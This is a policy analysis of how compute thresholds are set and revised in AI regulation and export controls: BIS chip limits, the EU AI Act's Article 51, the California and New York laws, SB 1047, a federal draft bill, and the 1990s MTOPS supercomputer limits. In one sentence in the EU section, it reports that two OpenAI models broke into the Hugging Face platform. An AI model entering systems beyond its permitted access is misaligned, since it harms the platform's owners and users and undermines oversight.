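BIS has not adopted Moolenaar's proposal. Until 15 January 2026, it presumed that it would refuse to license chips such as the H200 for China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect that day, and BIS now considers applications case by case for chips below two fixed limits, including the H200. The November 2026 rule added a limit on data centres that rent computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

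| Current limit | Value | Does it move by formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of chips eligible for case-by-case review | TPP below 21,000 | No |
| Memory bandwidth of the same chips | Below 6,500 gigabytes per second | No |
| Volume of each eligible chip exported to China and Macau | At most 50 percent of the TPP shipped to US customers | Yes |
| Chips serving companies from embargoed countries at one data centre, or several linked ones | Licence required above 12 million TPP | No |

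The last figure equals about 570 chips at the speed limit of 21,000.

Only the 50 percent limit adjusts automatically. It caps exports of a chip at half of all US shipments of that chip since its launch, so weighting by performance makes no difference. If a company has shipped a million H200s to US customers, it may send up to 500,000 to China, and each additional 100,000 shipped to US customers raises the limit by 50,000. The limit stops rising once US customers switch to newer chips.

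This formula is easier to run than Moolenaar's because its main input is the seller's own sales record, which BIS can check. The exporter must also have an independent US laboratory confirm the performance of each shipment, which no one could require for a Chinese reference chip. But the limit has a different purpose, protecting supply for US customers, and is far looser. If a fifth of the 14 million US chips were eligible models, the limit would be half of those, or 1.4 million. By chip count, that would use up Moolenaar's whole 10 percent before adding any Huawei chips.

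The other limits change only when BIS writes a new rule. In BIS's announcement of the January rule, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". The agency can act fast because export control law lets it skip the usual notice and comment period. It filed the November rule for public inspection on a Monday and put it into force that Thursday.

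Companies had little time to prepare. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, reports that chip manufacturers can no longer rely on a customer's own specifications to judge how powerful a design is, so Chinese designers have to prove that their chips comply. Some of the affected chips are made with decade-old processes and go into phones, televisions and cars.

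## Fixed numbers with a duty to review: the EU AI Act and US state laws

BIS can revise its fixed chip limits at any time, but it has no duty to. The EU AI Act also sets a fixed number, 10^25 FLOP, but requires the European Commission to keep it up to date. In California's weaker version, a state agency advises the legislature every year on whether to change the number. Both laws rely on a body to decide revisions, so they work only if officials and politicians act. The Commission has had the power to revise its number since August 2024 and does not appear to have used it by early December 2026.

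### How a model comes under Article 51

Article 51 sets out which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" under the Act. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text).

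The 10^25 presumption is a shortcut for the first route. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

Developers can contest the classification by submitting arguments with the notification that their model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The company bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model keeps its classification. A company with a finished model could, for instance, submit its poor benchmark results. Erben and colleagues point out that this is harder for a company that has only committed its chips to a training run, because there is no model to test yet. Such a company could still compare its planned design with existing models.

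The Commission can also apply the same rules to a model below the threshold. It may designate one on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

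These exceptions can partly correct a badly set threshold. If it is too low, harmless models can be exempted, and if it is too high, the Commission can add dangerous models that fall below it. But each exception takes staff time and covers only one model. With dozens of models above the threshold, its level still largely determines the regulator's workload.

### The steps to a new number

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could require an amendment. These developments can be reasons to raise the number or to lower it, so the Commission has to decide which to do. The phrase "state of the art" suggests a threshold that stays near the most advanced models, which favours an increase.

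Article 97 sets out the procedure for a delegated act:

1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts from the member states. It normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. The Commission adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.
3. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object. Either of them can extend this period by another three months.
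4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so earlier if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

Blocking the Commission's act takes a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. Neither can amend it, so they have to accept the new number or keep the old one. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

The objection period alone can last six months. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow 2.2-fold in that time. A threshold that equals one-tenth of the largest run when the Commission adopts it could equal only about one twenty-second when it takes effect, so the Commission would have to set a higher threshold at adoption.

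The AI Act has no urgent procedure for delegated acts. Some other EU laws do, and under those a delegated act applies immediately and lapses if the Parliament or the Council objects. After a sudden jump in capability, the Commission would have to designate individual models while the general threshold stayed the same.

Article 51(3) also has no deadline, which makes it hard to enforce. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but the regulation in that case set a deadline of 13 December 2013. A government that sued over the AI threshold would first have to prove that a revision had become "necessary", and the Commission could reply that it was still studying the question.

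### More than two years without a revision

By the summer of 2025, the Commission was planning an update. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that it would brief the member states on 18 September at a meeting of the European AI Board, where their representatives coordinate. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Act already has such a mechanism for exceptional cases, so they presumably wanted a more routine one.

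The plan was still in place in February 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. This combination is awkward because the Commission relies on those criteria to designate models below the threshold, and a higher threshold would leave more models that it could reach only by designation.

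By April the Commission had still not committed to a change. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that experts and governments had urged an update and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. He saw the issue as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market while remaining predictable.

The European Parliament and Council then amended the Act itself through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July meant to simplify the Act's implementation. The amendments took effect on 27 July and did not change Articles 51 and 52. Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, dated 30 July, still has the 10^25 presumption, the same grounds for rebuttal and designation, and the same duty to revise. This fits Bertuzzi's report from the previous summer that the Commission preferred to keep the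 threshold out of the wider simplification package because it could change the number on its own.

Lawmakers faced a similar choice elsewhere in the Act when they negotiated the Omnibus. The Commission had wanted the start of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to depend on when technical standards were ready. A&amp;O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final text instead delays the rules to fixed dates, December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Fixed dates are less flexible but easier for companies to plan around, since the standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

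The 10^25 figure began to matter much more on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, would enforce the rules from that day. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties had applied for a year without any fines. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August.

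The threshold was almost certainly still 10^25 in early December. No delegated act to change it had become public, and one adopted after the end of August could not have taken effect by then unless both the Parliament and the Council had waived the objection period.

This is a poor record for a duty to revise, because the conditions were favourable. France and Germany wanted a higher number, the Commission's own outside study recommended one, and the Commission could act without new legislation. The delay did help companies, which have known since 2024 exactly which figure would apply. They could not have known this under a formula linked to the frontier.

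### Fixed review dates or a permanent assessor?

That outside study, by Erben and colleagues, also advised the Commission on how to organise revisions. Its summary proposes that the enforcement authority hold a review twice a year, with the option of an extra one when something important happens. Its chapter on thresholds tentatively recommends ongoing assessment by a dedicated regulatory body. The two proposals are compatible if a permanent staff follows the field all year and prepares the scheduled reviews.

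Erben and colleagues doubt that fixed review dates alone are enough. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and everyone expects the July review to double it. A company planning a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP can wait a few weeks and avoid the duties. A periodic review may also miss a gradual change in the relationship between compute and capability, because reviewers examine the evidence at only one moment.

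The staff of a permanent body would also gain experience in measuring training compute and judging new methods, which is difficult for a committee that meets twice a year. Foreign regulators could share information with the body, so that companies could not easily escape the rules by moving to a country with a more lenient threshold.

The study acknowledges that developers could face unexpected assessments and that a company could influence the body through strategic disclosure. For example, a company might demonstrate an alarming ability in a small research model that it never intends to release. If the body responded by lowering the threshold, the company's smaller rivals would take on new duties, while the company would lose nothing because its main models were already covered.

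Third, ongoing assessment needs staff with technical and regulatory expertise, and rules that keep their decisions transparent and accountable. The EU is still building this capacity. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described a meeting at which the AI Office presented an overview of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The scientific panel now has a chair and a vice-chair. Such briefings and appointments are part of what a permanent assessor would need, but none has yet led to a new threshold.

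Even a well-staffed body depends on what companies tell it. After two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports that he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

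Erben and colleagues recommend that the regulator publish an expected range for future thresholds. This forward guidance would reduce uncertainty for developers. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP in January and the regulator expected training compute to grow four- to fivefold a year, it would announce a range of 2.0 to 2.2 × 10^26 for July and 4 to 5 × 10^26 for the following January. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^26 could see that its model would probably be covered if it finished in July, but not if it finished the next January. The guidance would not be binding, so the regulator could depart from it after a breakthrough.

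The study also mentions emergency adjustments for unexpected breakthroughs and a minimum period between ordinary changes. These could sensibly be combined by applying the minimum period to every increase in the threshold and allowing emergency changes only to lower it, with published reasons. A sudden jump in capability may require lowering the threshold quickly, whereas raising it quickly only relieves companies of duties a few months early.

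Current EU law, however, barely allows an emergency adjustment. Even if a permanent body reached its conclusion in a week, the new number would still have to wait for the Parliament and the Council. Unless lawmakers added an urgent procedure to Article 97, ongoing assessment would help mostly by speeding up the designation of individual models.

Erben and colleagues would prefer not to lower the threshold if other tools are available. They suggest that if efficiency gains ever outpaced the growth in compute, the law might have to add a condition, such as a model's development date, to exclude older models. They also ask whether the authority could fund its own experiments on algorithmic efficiency, in which researchers remove one improvement at a time and measure the effect.

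The study recommends raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP for now. That looked reasonable in 2025, when the aim was to focus on 10 to 20 leading models. It looks less safe since Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of its frontier models were at or below that level. Had the Commission followed the recommendation, the presumption would have missed most of Anthropic's frontier models, and the AI Office would have had to bring them in through benchmarks or designation. By not acting, the Commission happened to keep the threshold low enough that it could still cover them.

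### California, New York and Illinois

US states have written their own thresholds. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, reports in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But a transparency law still has to define who must be transparent, and that definition can go out of date.

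California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model must report critical safety incidents, among other duties. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks.

The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It considers whether the compute figure still identifies frontier models and whether the definition of a large developer is still suitable, then sends recommendations to the legislature. The department cannot change the number itself, so an update needs a new bill passed by both houses and signed by the governor.

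SB 53 also sets criteria for the department's definition. Developers should be able to tell as early as possible, ideally before training, whether the law will cover them. The definition should be simple to apply and easy for outsiders to verify. The department must consult academics, companies and the open-source community, and it should follow a federal definition if one suits the law's purpose. These criteria favour training compute over benchmark scores and effective compute, so the law is likely to keep a compute threshold even if its level changes.

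*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53, describes deciding which companies the law should cover as one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. It describes the law's main purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. That purpose makes a weak review power easier to defend. If the threshold is wrong for a year, the state loses some information, which is less serious than exempting a dangerous model from a ban. The loss could still be considerable, because a 10^26 threshold excludes the same Anthropic models that a higher EU threshold would have missed.

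The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered much cheaper models made by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. This addition was useful because distillation can transfer a great deal of ability with little compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53, with the same 10^26 figure and a $500 million revenue test.

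The revised act creates an AI office within New York's Department of Financial Services. The office can oversee developers, but the compute figure is part of the statute, so changing it is presumably up to the legislature, as in California. Illinois followed with a law that, according to the Carnegie report, was also inspired by SB 53.

Three separate state laws make revision harder in practice. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 and New York did not, a developer with a model of 5 × 10^26 would be exempt from California's duties but would still have to do most of the work to comply with New York's. Lowering the threshold in one state would have more effect, because developers that serve the whole country would have to comply with the strictest law. The first state to lower its threshold would therefore set the standard for the others, whether or not their legislatures agreed.

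### The indexed cost test in SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have created a threshold that changed without new legislation. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training.

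From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figure by regulation, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency failed to issue a regulation in time, 10^26 would have remained in force. The dollar figure would have risen automatically each year with the state's consumer price index.

| Rule | Who reviews the compute figure | Can the reviewer change it? | What happens if nobody acts |
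|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes, unless the Parliament or Council objects | The threshold stays at 10^25 |
| California's SB 53 | Department of Technology | No, it advises the legislature | The threshold stays at 10^26 |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency | Yes, with the board's approval | The compute figure stays at 10^26, but the cost figure rises with inflation |

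Indexing the cost to consumer prices was a minor detail, because the cost test would have moved mainly as computing got cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If performance per dollar then improves by 49 percent a year, as Epoch AI finds for chips, the same money buys 49 percent more computing each year. The table uses an inflation rate of 3 percent, with the first adjustment in 2026.

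| Year | Cost threshold | Compute this buys (FLOP) | Compute without inflation indexing (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $100 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 2025 | $100 million | 2.1 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | $103 million | 3.3 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | $106 million | 5.0 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^26 |

By 2027 the law would have covered only runs about as large as the one for Grok 4. Inflation indexing accounts for just 6 percent of that figure. A cost test is therefore a form of automatic indexing even with no index in the text, because the amount of computing needed to meet it changes with the market price.

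A single company would find it hard to manipulate this threshold, because it could understate its own cost estimate but could not change the average market price. The rule is also predictable, because the price that counts is the one at the start of training. But cloud prices can rise when chips are scarce. If they doubled, $100 million would buy half as much compute, and the law would cover smaller models for reasons unrelated to risk.

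The cost test is least reliable when capabilities advance unexpectedly. When a better algorithm makes a dangerous capability cheaper to reach, a model with that capability is more likely to fall below the cost threshold, and the threshold's yearly increase makes this more likely still. SB 1047's drafters wanted to protect small companies, and the increase helped do that. They left the agency to address the risk, but it could have changed only the compute threshold, and lowering that would have had no effect on a model that cost less than $100 million.

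In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the figure of 10^26 but replaced the model-cost test with one based on the company's revenue. A revenue test protects small companies more directly and doesn't exempt a large company's model just because it was cheap to train.

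### The dispute over 10^25 in a federal bill

The choice of number has since become a national dispute. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft AI safety bill in Congress that would classify models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, thought some ideas in the bill could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

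Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, the leading models are at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about a hundred times the proposed threshold. Sacks argued that small developers would have to pay for safeguards designed for much more advanced systems, and that the law would give large companies an advantage because they could absorb such costs more easily.

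The figures support part of this argument. If prices follow the 49 percent trend, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $3 million in 2026 and will cost under $700,000 in 2030, which many start-ups could afford. Sacks's "eventually" is therefore fair if Congress passes the number and never updates it, and the EU's experience shows how easily that can happen. The objection is weaker against a bill with a working procedure for raising the threshold.

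The threshold's importance also depends on what happens to a model above it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) summarises the draft, which Politico had obtained. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their frontier models. An evaluator who found a catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model's release.

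The judge could ban a model only if it might cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure around 50 or more people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. An ordinary start-up would therefore face little chance of a ban, and its main burden would be the evaluations. The developer may have to pay the evaluator, and the fee would be harder on a company whose training run cost $3 million than on one that spent $700 million.

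Anthropic defended its draft bill as "sensible policies" that follow the framework it had promoted since June. This defends the bill as a whole but does not explain why the threshold should be 10^25. The best argument for that number comes from Anthropic's later disclosure about its own models. A federal law with a threshold of 10^26 would not cover most of Anthropic's frontier models. A threshold near 10^27, where Sacks places the leading models, would exclude nearly all models.

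The draft also uses compute as a first filter before an evaluation, as Heim and Koessler recommend. The compute threshold should be low enough to catch efficient models, provided that harmless ones can be cleared easily. The EU AI Act lets a developer present evidence that its model poses no systemic risk. A federal law could offer a short initial test and require the full evaluation only if the result raised concern.

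Congress could meet most of Sacks's objection by adding a revenue condition like California's, without raising the compute threshold. The expensive duties would then apply only to large companies, whose efficient models would remain covered. But a small company could also build a dangerous model, so the law would need a power to designate individual models, as in Article 51, and an agency with enough staff to notice them.

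## US export limits on powerful computers, 1990s to 2006

US controls on computer exports show how officials behave when they have to revise a computing threshold many times. AI laws are too new to show this. From the early 1990s, companies needed a government licence to sell fast computers to certain countries, and ordinary computers kept catching up with the limit. Presidents raised the limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002, and in 2006 the government changed how it measured computer speed.

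### What the limit measured

The Commerce Department began rating computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, in 1991. MTOPS measures speed, whereas an AI training threshold counts all the operations in a training run. Manufacturers calculated the rating from a machine's specifications without running a program on it. The rating depended mostly on the processor's clock rate, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office).

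To sell a machine above the limit, an exporter had to apply to the Department of Commerce for a licence, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State helped review the application. A licence typically set conditions on where the buyer kept the computer and how it was used, and US officials were supposed to check later that the buyer was meeting them.

From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. Western Europe and Japan were in tier 1 and needed no licence, while sales to tier 4, which included Iran and Libya, were essentially banned. Most of the argument was about the roughly 50 countries in tier 3, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers there needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS, and civilian buyers needed one above 7,000.

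### Seven revisions

The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 over time. The first two rows predate the tiers. The figures come from GAO's reports and from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service study.

| Change | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Multiple of the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – |
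| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 (now also for military buyers) | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The limit rose 974-fold in ten years, an average of 99 percent a year. The average from 1996, when the tiers began, was 73 percent.

Officials raised the limits much faster than ordinary computers improved. Intel's 386 chip of 1985 rated about 6 MTOPS, a Pentium III of October 1999 rated 1,710, and McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktops of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000. These figures imply growth of roughly 45 to 50 percent a year, or about 40- to 60-fold in a decade.

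The limit rose about fifteenfold between the July 1999 and January 2002 decisions, partly because US officials kept choosing a bigger machine as their reference. They based the 1999 limit on a computer with eight Intel processors of about 1,750 MTOPS each, and the 2002 limit on one with 32 Intel Itanium processors of about 6,500 MTOPS each. Faster chips contributed a factor of 3.7 to the increase, and the larger number of chips contributed a factor of 4.

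The limit also changed at uneven intervals. It stayed the same for three and a half years after January 1996, while ordinary chips became about four times as fast. The government then raised it five times in two and a half years.

### The waiting period

In 1997, companies exported several fast computers without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China, as GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reports. Congress responded in the defence authorization act for 1998, which President Clinton signed that November. The U.S. Code's *Title 50* reproduces the relevant sections:

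1. A company that wants to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country must notify Commerce, which has 24 hours to tell the other agencies.
2. If any of them objects in writing within 10 days, the company needs a licence.
3. The president may raise the 2,000 figure, but must first send Congress a report. It has to cover the availability of such computers from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security.
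4. The new figure takes effect only after a waiting period, which was originally 180 days.

The wait applied to the notification level. The president could still raise the civilian licence limit at once, and did so in July 1999, but exporters had to keep notifying Commerce of every sale above the old notification level until January 2000. The higher licence limit for military buyers also took effect then.

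GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that by October manufacturers were selling the AMD Athlon chip, rated at 2,130 MTOPS, and the Motorola G4, rated at 2,469. Sellers therefore had to give advance notice and wait up to ten days before selling a computer with just one of these chips to a civilian in China, although the president had already decided that machines several times faster no longer needed a licence.

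The number of affected sales grew quickly. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* reports that the White House had warned of a "bureaucratic logjam" when companies were exporting only about two such computers a week. By GAO's count, which includes processor upgrades, the government approved 4,092 for tier 3 countries from November 1997 to August 1999, or about 44 a week. GAO estimated that 141 of them, or 3.4 percent, might have been going to sensitive users.

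The act also required Commerce to inspect each of these computers after delivery. By January 2002, Commerce had more than 700 inspections outstanding in China. An official testified that some were for computers that were no longer fast enough to be controlled.

At 50 percent growth a year, ordinary chips gain about 22 percent in 180 days. Manufacturers faced a bigger problem than this average suggests, because a new chip can bring most of a year's progress in one day. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected one rated at 6,100 that autumn. Manufacturers needed the president to act half a year before a launch, based on their own product plans, for the notification level to be suitable on launch day.

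Industry wanted a 30-day wait, but GAO's Harold Johnson told a Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing in May 2000 that 30 days would leave Congress too little time (*Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers*, 2000). His staff had already spent about eight weeks on the February revision and expected to need another four to six, though he thought GAO could work faster with immediate access to Commerce's information.

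In October 2000 Congress shortened the wait to 60 days, but only for later proposals. The notification level of 28,000 MTOPS that President Clinton had proposed in August still could not take effect until 26 February 2001. By then it was out of date, because Clinton had announced a licence limit of 85,000 MTOPS in January.

Manufacturers lose only about 7 percent of chip growth to a 60-day wait, which seems reasonable in exchange for outside review. But Johnson estimated that GAO was taking more than 60 days to finish each review.

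### Limits based on forecasts

Johnson told the senators that the executive branch had relaxed controls "based on anticipated, not actual, sales". The committee's chairman, Fred Thompson, called the process a self-fulfilling prophecy because those expectations came from US manufacturers' own plans. The long wait had made some forecasting unavoidable, since a notification level based on actual sales would already have been six months old when it took effect. Even so, officials should have checked the forecasts.

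The worst case was the rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. In a report to Congress, the president predicted that servers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002 and named ten companies as producers. GAO staff contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that, as of May, only Unisys was making such a server. Several of the others had no plans to make one because they saw no software or market for it.

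According to GAO, Unisys's director of government affairs co-chaired the industry coalition whose letter had prompted the revision, though Commerce replied that the letter was not the only reason. Commerce had reviewed manufacturers' websites but had not formally studied what foreign companies could supply, and senior officials told GAO that they lacked the resources. This is a mild form of strategic disclosure, since the companies did not need to lie when an optimistic sales forecast was enough to move the limit.

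GAO also found that the presidents' reports omitted much of what the act required. The August 2000 report covered 22 military uses, while a government-sponsored study listed 172 that ran on computers within the new limit. The 2001 report did not assess what China or Russia could do with machines between 85,000 and 190,000 MTOPS. Yet computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the US Defense Department's computing needs. Defense officials said that the market and their view of what they could control had determined the 190,000 figure.

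GAO had trouble judging such views because export control laws and regulations did not define "widely available" or "uncontrollable". By May 2000 Commerce had defined controllability, partly by sales volume, but Johnson testified that the government still relied on forecasts. In 1999 the Defense Department said manufacturers would produce computers with four and eight processors in the millions. But an industry study the department had used forecast sales in 2000 of about 550,000 four-processor computers and under 200,000 eight-processor computers.

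Commerce told GAO that its 2001 review had been thorough and had included talks with other agencies and foreign governments, but gave GAO no documents to show this. It also considered the act's three criteria too static for a market in which anyone could link cheap machines together. In 1999, Commerce and Defense had argued that the most serious security issue was the US military's reliance on a healthy computer industry. The State Department accepted that the 2001 report had gaps, but denied that they affected its main finding that nobody could control such computers effectively any more.

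Dan Hoydysh, speaking for the industry coalition at the Senate hearing, argued that exports pay for the research that keeps US companies ahead. He said that four of the ten largest server makers were foreign, and that his members wanted relief for business servers with two to eight processors, not for supercomputers rated in the millions of MTOPS. GAO reported that only about 6 percent of US exports of these computers went to tier 3 countries between January 1996 and September 1997, which partly answers the argument about lost sales.

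GAO was right that officials had not done the analysis the law required. But even a perfect analysis of military uses would not have made a limit enforceable, and the State Department had the better case on enforceability. Licensing was also blocking very few exports by then. In 2001, Commerce received 16 applications to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved all but one.

### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

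The limit applied to each computer separately, but a buyer could connect many small computers into a cluster and divide a calculation among them. By May 1999, people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. That was ten times the civilian limit at the time, and two and a half times the limit the president set in August 2000.

Clusters were also cheap to build. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that linking the machines added 10 to 30 percent to their cost. The resulting cluster performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Operating a cluster took a lot of manual work, but the laboratory expected this to matter less in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap.

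Officials disagreed about how much computer clusters weakened the controls. Some calculations cannot be split into parts that run at the same time, and some battlefield uses need answers faster than clusters can provide them. A Defense Department study of October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match the stand-alone machines that US companies sold, and that foreign clusters did not justify lifting controls on every class of fast computer. The State Department replied that clusters could do the vast majority of the same work, though somewhat more slowly.

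Multiplying one machine's MTOPS rating by the number of machines overstates a cluster's speed, because it ignores the time the machines spend distributing tasks and exchanging results. Raising the limit to 70,000 MTOPS would have removed the inconsistency between clusters and single machines, but it would also have let buyers get a single machine of that speed, which is more convenient than a cluster. Current US chip limits also apply to each chip separately, so some proposals add a cap on the total.

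### Adjusted Peak Performance

Experts had known about other faults in MTOPS for years. A group that met in December 1997 found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. The rating also counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary processors had become very good at handling because multimedia programs use them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), this could overstate a cheap machine's scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. The rating arguably understated the performance of the machines the government cared about most, vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once.

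The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, and weights them by type of processor:

adjusted peak performance = sum over processors of (weight × peak 64-bit speed)

A computer's peak speed is multiplied by 0.9 if it uses vector processors and by 0.3 if it uses other types. The result is expressed in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. The limit became 0.75 WT. A vector machine with a peak speed of 2 teraflops scores 1.8 WT and needs a licence, while a non-vector machine of the same speed scores 0.6 WT and does not. The bureau calls the 0.3 weight a rough approximation, based on how the two types compared across a representative range of applications.

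Officials recognised that Chinese clusters already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers, and they took account of clusters when they set the limit under the new formula. They concentrated the controls on specialised machines that were harder to imitate, and the formula did not stop anyone from building clusters.

Changing the performance measure took far longer than changing the threshold. More than eight years passed between the 1997 meeting and the new rule in April 2006. One obstacle was the 1998 act, which specified MTOPS. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer provisions. Another obstacle was the need for consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. In 2002 the State Department dismissed a similar measure as unacceptable to the other members, but they agreed to Adjusted Peak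 Performance in December 2005.

### What a formula could have done

GAO's 2000 report describes a proposal from Sandia National Laboratory to index the limit to commercial chips. Every six months, or when a company petitioned, Commerce would determine which US processors had entered mass production in the previous 180 days. It would have 30 days to decide. The limit would then be a fixed multiple of one such chip's performance:

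limit = multiple × MTOPS rating of a mass-produced chip

The proposal leaves the multiple open. The table uses eight, to match the eight-processor computer behind the July 1999 limit, and rounds the results.

| Date | Rating of one chip or desktop (MTOPS) | Limit by formula | Actual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | 1,710 (Pentium III) | 13,700 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 3,000 to 4,000 (fastest mass-market chip) | 24,000 to 32,000 | 28,000 |
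| January 2002 | 6,500 (Itanium, not yet mass-produced) | 52,000 | 190,000 |
| 2004 | 6,000 to 12,000 (new desktop) | 48,000 to 96,000 | 190,000 |

Until 2000, the formula would have given almost the same limits as the officials set, without a presidential decision each time. After that, the two would have diverged because officials moved from eight processors to 32. The officials might have had good reasons, but under a formula, they would have had to change the multiple openly and explain why.

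The formula would also have used past sales, so the mistaken Itanium forecast would not have affected it. Chipmakers could have predicted the limit fairly well from their own launch plans. They could still have influenced it. Sandia suggested that 100 or 500 domestic sales might be enough to show that a product was commercial, and a company could arrange that many with friendly customers. A higher sales requirement would have fixed this.

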